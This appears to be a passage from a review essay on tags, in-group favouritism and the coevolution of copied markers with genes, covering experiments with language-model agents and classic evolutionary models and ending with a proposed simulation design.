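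Kundu and colleagues then told agents where the score supposedly came from. When the source was a comparison of random coin tosses, which cannot predict anyone's behaviour, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated the score as noise, though they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. A mimic could forge a high score to exploit the models that relied on it. The game lasted only one round, so the agents could not retaliate or learn from play that the score was worthless.

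An agent's underlying model may also serve as a marker. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a repeated public goods game, in which contributions benefit the whole group but each player does better by not contributing. Telling a model that it was playing against itself raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. Kundu and colleagues cite work in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether the two shared a model. If so, the name of an agent's model helps only as evidence of how the agent will reason.

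### Strategies that pass from agent to agent

These experiments have no generations, so they cannot show whether a marker would survive selection. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early study with generations. Its agents played a repeated donor game, a form of the donation game, over ten generations. The top half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o.

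Selection need not be the cause of such a rise. If a model tends to make strategies slightly more cooperative when it rewrites them, cooperation will increase even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule this out.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Every agent answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. In the control, a neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and gave their replacements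 rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents' prompts. The agents never learned the rules and received no feedback.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection may not explain all of the rise in accuracy from 37 to 94 per cent. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random, apparently because the model's rewrites tended to encourage longer working. With only ten runs per condition, that rise could be chance (p = 0.12). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final rounds of the conditions. In the market that charged for tokens, they could attribute both changes to selection. In the market that fined errors, they could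 attribute the higher accuracy to selection, but not the greater use of tokens.

A study of copied markers would need the same control. If cooperators with a new label became common, the experimenter would have to show that this did not also happen when labels and strategies were copied at random.

### Hundreds of agents without names

Another way to exclude bias in rewriting is to stop strategies from changing once written. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies in words and then turn them into computer code. The models wrote half the strategies under instructions to be collective and half under instructions to be selfish. In each of 2,000 generations, users in a simulated population of 512 compared payoffs with a random peer and were more likely to adopt the peer's model and attitude if the peer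 had earned more. The table gives the share of users with a collective attitude at the end, and total welfare on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
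| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

The games themselves explain part of the difference. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 is doubled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to chance assortment. If half the population is collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, but a group of 64 almost never does. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also found that interaction can magnify or overturn the biases of individual models, or create new ones, and that this effect does not change in proportion to the number of agents.

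A marker could provide the assortment that large groups lack, but the agents could not use one. Each saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were or which model had written their strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) comes closer to testing the model's identity. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds per match. Populations of 12 began with four players of each type, and successful types replaced others until one remained. With the standard prompt, aggressive players took over in 2 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

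These differences might reflect how well each model turned its ideas into code. *Not a Monolith* (2026), by the same author, used a single model to code the strategies from four Chinese laboratories. Aggressive players still took over at different rates, from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An opponent could therefore learn something useful from a model's name. Aggressive strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated with one another 41 per cent of the time, while those by GPT-5.4 Mini did so less than 1 per cent of the time. But each population contained strategies from only one model, so the name would have been the same for every opponent. The programs were not told the name and responded only to moves. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves populations that mix providers as an open question.

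Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, let eight agents imitate better-scoring strategies in a dilemma about splitting restaurant bills. Cooperation depended on explicit punishment and required no marker. McElreath and colleagues used the same mechanism, punishment, to explain cooperation within ethnic groups.

### Incentives or human text

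When an agent receives nothing from the game either way, the effect of a bare label must come from the model's training rather than from incentives. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, found favouritism without any game when they asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Devitt reports in *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, a news article on that research, that filtering polarising text out of the training data reduced the bias. This is the most direct evidence that human writing is a source of the bias.

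Incentives do not explain the history effect well either. An agent maximising its points in Chen's one-off decisions would keep all ten. Yet after a shared history, agents on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models kept fewer than three, and gave most of the rest to their own group if that was the norm they had seen. The agents picked up the particular norm from the game, but were ready to follow it because of their training. Chen argues that a model reciting findings about minimal groups from its training data would not copy its own group in favouring the other side. That rules out recitation of one well-known result, but the training data also describes people conforming to those around them, which the models could be imitating.

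After training a model on human text, developers adjust its behaviour. That may be why Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but hardly any favouritism. Lee tested only adjusted models, because the earlier versions could not reliably answer in the required format. Those results therefore do not show how much of the bias came from the human text.

Rewards can produce a similar bias without any human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned from scratch, using only images and rewards. They came to favour one colour over another because they had been rewarded with it more often. Enough good experiences with the other colour removed the bias, but this took longer than acquiring it. By contrast, the language models in the labelled societies did not change during the experiment, and the agents had no labels in the populations where payoffs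 decided which strategies spread.

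## Can a copied marker steer genetic evolution? Models with two kinds of inheritance

People can copy a marker from anybody during their lives, but they get genes only from their parents. The two kinds of inheritance are coupled if a copied trait changes which genes leave more descendants, and those genes change what people copy. In the standard example, dairy farming spread partly by imitation, and where people drank milk, selection favoured genes that let adults digest it. Those genes then made dairy farming more worthwhile.

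Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, apply the idea to social life. They argue that early humans increasingly depended on coordinating with their neighbours, for example on where to gather or which gesture meant a snake. This could have selected for an "ethnic psychology", a tendency to adopt arbitrary markers and to prefer dealing with and learning from people who share them. A colour or an accent has no direct survival benefit, so it can affect genes only by changing who deals with whom.

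### Selection for noticing markers

In McElreath and colleagues' model of marked groups, e is the chance that a person meets a random member of the group instead of someone with the same marker, and r is the rate at which people take their marker and their norm from different individuals. Both stay constant during a simulation. McElreath and colleagues argue that if genes influenced e and r, selection would reduce both once markers carried information.

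Take the mixed population from their example, with half the people following each norm and 82 per cent wearing the marker that usually goes with their norm. Let d, the gain from matching, be 0.5. Someone with the usual combination shares a norm with 82 per cent of the people who wear the same marker and with 50 per cent of random partners, so their average payoff is

1 + d[0.82(1 − e) + 0.5e].

| Chance of a random partner (e) | Usual combination (82%) | Unusual combination (18%) | Average over everyone | If marker and norm agree only half the time |
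|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

People with the unusual combination do worse by seeking out their own marker, because it leads them to followers of the other norm. A gene that lowers e would occur in both kinds of people, so its advantage is the difference in average payoff between e = 1 and e = 0, which is 0.10. If payoffs translate directly into numbers of offspring and the link between marker and norm stays this strong, such a gene would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 117 generations, or some 3,000 years. With d = 0.05 it would take about 925 generations. If marker and norm agree only half the time, the gene has no advantage.

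The argument about r is similar. People who copy marker and norm from the same person get the usual combination 82 per cent of the time, and people who copy them from two random people get it half the time. If everyone meets only people with their own marker, those who copy from one person average 1.35 and those who copy from two average 1.25. If everyone meets at random, both groups average 1.25. Copying both traits from one person is therefore an advantage only where people already choose partners by marker. Choosing partners by marker is in turn an advantage only where copying has kept marker and norm together, so each tendency strengthens selection for the other.

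Selection would act mainly at borders, where markers are most informative. McElreath and colleagues limit the claim to cases where other things are equal, since people may have other reasons to deal with outsiders or to learn different things from different people. They also allow that e could fall through "an analogous process operating on cultural rules for interaction". A custom of trading with people who share one's marker would have the same effect as a gene for preferring them.

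### Fixed ethnicity and copied tags

In *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, Hales and Edmonds (2018) asked what happens when people can't change one marker but can copy another. Their 1,000 agents never reproduced or died. Each had one of two permanent ethnicities and a cultural tag with 1,000 possible values. Each also had a rule that defined its group as everybody, agents of its own ethnicity, agents with its own tag, or only agents who shared both. Two other traits determined whether it helped members of its group and whether it helped outsiders.

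In each cycle, every agent chose a partner from its own group, if the group had another member, and could give up 0.1 points to give that partner 0.2. It then compared its score with that of a random agent and, if the other agent's score was higher, copied all of that agent's traits except ethnicity. Tags also had a 1 in 100 chance of changing at random each cycle, and the other copied traits had a 1 in 1,000 chance.

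Agents helped in 92 per cent of encounters. About 80 per cent of them defined their group by tag alone and 20 per cent by tag and ethnicity together, while almost none used ethnicity alone. With two ethnicities of equal size and no discrimination, half of all help would go to the other ethnicity, but on average only 40 per cent did. This share varied widely over time. In some runs, help between ethnicities nearly stopped for long periods and then resumed, although overall helping stayed high.

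The swings come from the way groups start. As in Hales's model from 2000, groups form around new tags and collapse once cheats appear; none lasted more than 500 cycles. A group that insists on a shared ethnicity does badly if its first two members differ in ethnicity, because neither will help the other. If they match, it grows as fast as any other group. Among groups of this kind that reached ten members, nearly 70 per cent had started with two agents of the same ethnicity, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agents of the other ethnicity later copied the tag and the rule together, and the group split in two. With four ethnicities, matching first pairs were rarer, and the share of agents who discriminated in this way fell to about 4 per cent.

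All of this happened without any genetic change, so a sudden rise in ethnic discrimination is not by itself evidence of an inherited preference for one's own ethnicity. Influence in the model runs only from ethnicity to the copied rules, because ethnicity can't respond to anything. Hales and Edmonds suggest that slow evolution may have made people ready to favour whatever group they belong to, while culture determines which group that is. They left modelling slow inheritance and fast copying together to future work.

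Hales and Edmonds's result depends on agents who copy a successful neighbour wholesale. They call this a critical assumption, since agents who could pick out only the profitable traits would probably never cooperate. In the terms of McElreath and colleagues, they set r to zero. A model with genes would have to show, among other things, whether evolution would keep r at zero.

### A gene for taking norms to heart

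Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, built a model in which genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other, though it has no markers. People internalise a norm when they come to value it for its own sake and feel guilt or shame if they break it. In the model, one gene makes this possible, and it has a fitness cost u. Carriers can learn a useful norm, such as good hygiene, which raises fitness by a factor of 1 + t. They learn it from either parent with equal probability, and some who don't learn it from their parents learn it from the rest of society. People without the gene never hold the norm.

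Gintis used t = 0.3 and u = 0.05 in simulations, so a carrier with the norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235, compared with 1 for everyone else. Once the whole population has the gene and the norm, both persist. But the gene can't spread from a few carriers at these values. A rare carrier usually has children with a non-carrier. Half the children inherit the gene, and half of those learn the norm from the right parent, which leaves a quarter with both. A couple who would otherwise have two children must therefore have more than four, so the gene spreads only if

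(1 + t)(1 − u) > 2.

If people marry their own type with probability z, the left side is multiplied by 1 + z, which makes the requirement easier to meet. With the values above, z must exceed 62 per cent for the gene to spread. A visible marker showing who holds the norm could help people find partners of their own type. The gene can also spread if parents pass on the norm more reliably, or if the ability to internalise norms is useful for some other reason.

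Gintis then added a norm that lowers its follower's fitness by a share s and benefits the group. Carriers can't tell it from the useful kind, so it "hitchhikes" on the gene that the useful norm maintains. It survives if g exceeds s, where g is the share of carriers without the norm whom society converts when everyone else follows it. If people also tend to copy whoever is doing better, with strength a, the norm survives only if

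a < (g − s)/(1 − g).

With g = 0.3 and s = 0.05, a must stay below 0.36. People who imitate success too readily abandon the altruistic norm.

In a simulation of 256 groups that began with 100 members each, Gintis gave every group a different norm of this second kind, some harmful to the group and some helpful. Typically 5 per cent of each group migrated per round, and migrants dropped the norm when they moved. The share of people following such a norm rose from 10 to more than 85 per cent, and every harmful norm disappeared, because groups with helpful norms grew faster. The average tendency to copy success fell from 25 to 9 per cent as successful groups replaced failing ones.

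Biologists might object that a mutation could let carriers adopt useful norms and refuse those that require sacrifice, much as a falsebeard displays the beard without helping. Gintis replies that norms have no inherent feature that would let a gene distinguish the two kinds, and that if a norm did have one, other altruistic norms would replace it. This reply is more convincing for small sacrifices, such as telling the truth when a lie would bring a small gain, than for large ones, which people can notice without a special gene.

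Samuel Bowles and Gintis later made gene–culture coevolution central to their account of human altruism. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) reviews the dispute over such accounts. In some analytical models, a tendency to copy the majority undermines helping, and costly helping evolves more easily through genes than through culture. Critics also doubt that people follow a norm blindly when breaking it would raise their fitness.

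### When copied traits change faster than genes

Gintis's norms pass from parents to children at the same pace as genes, with some further learning from society. *On Meme-Gene Coevolution* (Bull, Holland and Blackmore, 2000) simulates what happens to genes when memes evolve faster. Blackmore had proposed that successful memes could drive genetic evolution by favouring people who were good at copying them, which might explain the large human brain and the enjoyment of music.

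The model represents a population's genes as 64 switches and its memes as another 64. Each switch contributes a value between 0 and 1 to the fitness of its own set, which is the average of these values. Each value depends on the switch's own position, on K other switches in the same set and on C switches in the other set, and the program draws all the values at random. In each generation, the program flips one switch in a set and keeps the change if the set's fitness rises. T is the number of meme generations per gene generation. Each result is an average over 100 runs of 5,000 gene generations.

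When C was low, the speed of the memes made no difference. Above a C of about 2, it mattered a great deal.

| Speed of memes | Effect on genes | Effect on memes |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than 1 meme generation per 30 gene generations | None | None |
| From there to 10 meme generations per gene generation | Increasing harm | Growing benefit once memes pass a tenth of the genes' speed |
| Faster than 10 per gene generation | Gene evolution effectively stops | Benefit levels off at about 30 |

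Where the coupling was strong, the genes ended with a fitness of about 0.5, which is what random settings would give. Genes still changed, but each improvement lost its value when the memes it depended on changed again.

In a second version, the program blocked some of the meme changes that would have lowered the genes' fitness. Bull and colleagues compare this with a brain that filters ideas the way an immune system filters germs. When memes changed quickly, the genes gained a lasting benefit only if the program blocked more than about 70 per cent of the harmful changes. At very high rates of blocking, the memes stopped improving.

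This result counts against the idea that memes steer genes, since the genes make no progress once memes change faster than a certain pace. But the program draws all effects at random, so a change in a meme doesn't predict which gene will be useful next. A marker's effect is more regular, because people gain by noticing it, whatever its colour, as long as it predicts behaviour. Each set of switches also represents a uniform population, so the model has no rare mimics, and its agents play no game.

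Kvasnička's *Replicator theory of coevolution of genes and memes* combines the two kinds of inheritance in a design closer to human learning. Each individual has one gene and one meme, and selection acts on the pair. Offspring inherit the gene with mutations and start from the parent's meme, which they may adjust to suit their own gene. Individuals can also adopt the meme of a fitter individual. Genes and memes have separate mutation rates, so an experimenter could make either change faster.

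### A moving target

Linguists and biologists have long argued over whether genes can adapt to something that changes as fast as a language. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018) describes a model by Chater, Reali and Christiansen in which a feature of language takes one of two forms. One version of a gene makes the first form easy to learn and the second hard, another does the reverse, and a neutral version makes both moderately hard. If the feature changes quickly enough, it becomes a "moving target", and genes specialised for either form don't become established.

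For example, suppose a specialist learns its favoured form with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, while a neutral learner has probability 0.7 for both. In a single generation, the specialist does better if its favoured form is the current one. Over many generations, if success multiplies from one to the next, the specialist does better only if its form is current more than 77 per cent of the time, so a feature that switches back and forth favours the neutral learner.

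Genetic adaptation to an arbitrary marker should be particularly difficult, because nothing keeps the marker from changing. Even if we generously assume d = 0.5, a gene for choosing partners by marker needs about 117 generations to spread. The sharp border in ear ornaments that Hodder mapped at Lake Baringo had lasted at least 80 years, or about three generations.

*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (2018) collects the replies. Natural selection can be fast where a population has plenty of genetic variation, and one estimate puts the rate of human genetic change over the last 40,000 years at more than 100 times the earlier rate. If individuals who learn a useful behaviour survive, selection can also favour those who learn it more easily, which is known as the Baldwin effect. Selection can also produce systems that cope with change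 in general, such as the immune system. And culture doesn't always change quickly, since the rate of language change depends on how often people use a feature and how large the population is.

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate the meaning of a particular marker from the general rule for using markers. Genes could not plausibly adapt to the rule "trust people who wear blue", because blue may mean something else in a century. The rule "prefer people who share your marker" remains useful however often the colour changes, provided that some marker predicts behaviour most of the time. The argument about e and r depends only on this second kind of stability. Evidence from language fits the distinction. *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (2012) notes that Aboriginal Australians, whose ancestors separated from those of Europeans at least 40,000 years ago, readily learn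 English. Children appear equally able to learn any language, so thousands of years of separate speech have not specialised them for their ancestors' language.

A stable target may still produce little genetic selection if culture already has the same effect. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* (2015) reports mathematical analyses in which cultural evolution amplifies a weak learning bias until it has the same effect as a strong one, so there is no selection for a stronger bias. Something similar could happen with markers. If custom already keeps random meetings down to 5 per cent, a gene that removed the rest would raise the average payoff in the worked example by only 0.005.

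General learning is another rival explanation. A person who notices which strangers are reliable, and what they have in common, will learn to use any marker that is informative and to ignore it when it stops being so, without needing an inherited preference for their own marker. In the experiment with triangles and circles, most players stopped paying to meet their own shape when shapes predicted nothing, as a general learner would. An inherited preference would have to offer something extra, such as a quicker start for the young, to spread among people who could already learn this way.

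### An experiment with fast codes and slow programs

A simulation could settle some of this, because it can record every gene, every copied marker and every payoff. But each existing model leaves out something such a simulation would need.

| Model | What passes to offspring | What agents copy | How fast they copy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElreath and colleagues | Nothing; e and r are constant | Norm and marker | Every period | Genes that can change |
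| Hales and Edmonds | Nothing; ethnicity is fixed | Tag, group rule and helping | Every cycle | Births and deaths |
| Gintis | Ability to internalise norms | Norms | From parents, with later conversion | Visible markers |
| Bull and colleagues | 64 gene switches | 64 meme switches | From slower than genes to much faster | A game and visible markers |

DeDeo and Miller's shibboleth machines had opening codes and played a repeated game, but they inherited the code together with the rest of their strategy. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which repeated-game programs inherit their structure slowly and copy their markers quickly.

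Such a model would be fairly easy to build. Several hundred programs play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a few subpopulations that occasionally exchange members, since mixing is what first links a marker to a behaviour. Each program inherits its internal states and their moves from one parent, with rare mutations. It also inherits its readiness to discriminate, which is the probability that it treats a partner differently when their markers differ. The marker itself isn't inherited. A young program copies one from another program in its subpopulation and can later replace it by copying a program that has scored more. The experimenter sets how many rounds of copying fit into a lifetime, over a range like the one that Bull and colleagues covered.

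A marker matters much only when games are short, but an opening code uses up too many moves in a short game. With Axelrod's payoffs and ten rounds, programs that open with cooperate, cooperate, defect do better than constant defectors only if they make up more than one in six of the population, while tit-for-tat players need to be only more than one in 17. Displayed markers avoid this problem, and a second version of the model could use the opening code with longer games.

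Fast copying also weakens the link between marker and behaviour. When a program copies a marker but keeps its own structure, the effect is the same as recombination. If a fifth of the programs take the marker of a random program in each round of copying, the covariance between marker and behaviour shrinks by a fifth each time, and 11 per cent of it remains after ten rounds. If a fiftieth do so, 82 per cent remains. Copying successful programs could speed up the loss by giving defectors the markers of cooperators. Migration and new markers would have to restore the link as quickly as copying destroys it.

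The two most important measurements are the covariance between marker and behaviour, taken before and after each round of copying, and the strength of selection on the readiness to discriminate. The experimenter can calculate the strength of selection in each generation by comparing the number of offspring of programs with high and low readiness. If coupling works as McElreath and colleagues expect, selection for discrimination should appear after the covariance rises and fade when it falls. The experimenter should also record the average payoff, since discrimination can spread while everyone ends up worse off.

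Several controls would be necessary:

- Shuffled markers. Before each match the experimenter deals the existing markers out at random, as Efferson et al. did with their shapes. Every marker stays as common as before, but none predicts behaviour. If discrimination still spreads, programs must gain simply by refusing to help some of their partners. With an opening code, shuffling would also change the moves and so the scores, which is another reason to start with displayed markers.
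- Copying without selection. Programs copy the markers of random others, whatever their scores. In a further condition, survival is random as well, as in the neutral condition of the market study with language models, to show how far the readiness to discriminate drifts by itself.
- Slow markers. Offspring inherit the marker along with the structure, which separates the effect of having a marker from the effect of copying it quickly.
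- Rival learners. Some programs ignore markers and go by their partner's moves, and others learn from experience what each marker means. If these displace the programs with an inherited readiness to discriminate, general learning is the better explanation.

The experiment should also include two kinds of game. In the ordinary dilemma with short matches, mimics gain, so the marker should keep losing its meaning. In the second game, the subpopulations begin with different ways of cooperating, such as steady cooperation and taking turns. A program then gains nothing by showing the wrong marker, so the marker should keep its meaning much longer, and selection on the readiness to discriminate should be steadier.

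If discrimination rose under real markers but not under shuffled ones, that would show that copied markers had changed the course of genetic evolution. Coupling also requires that genetic evolution change how markers spread. To test this, the experimenter could place the evolved programs and their unevolved ancestors in separate fresh populations, give both the same new markers, and see whether the markers spread differently.
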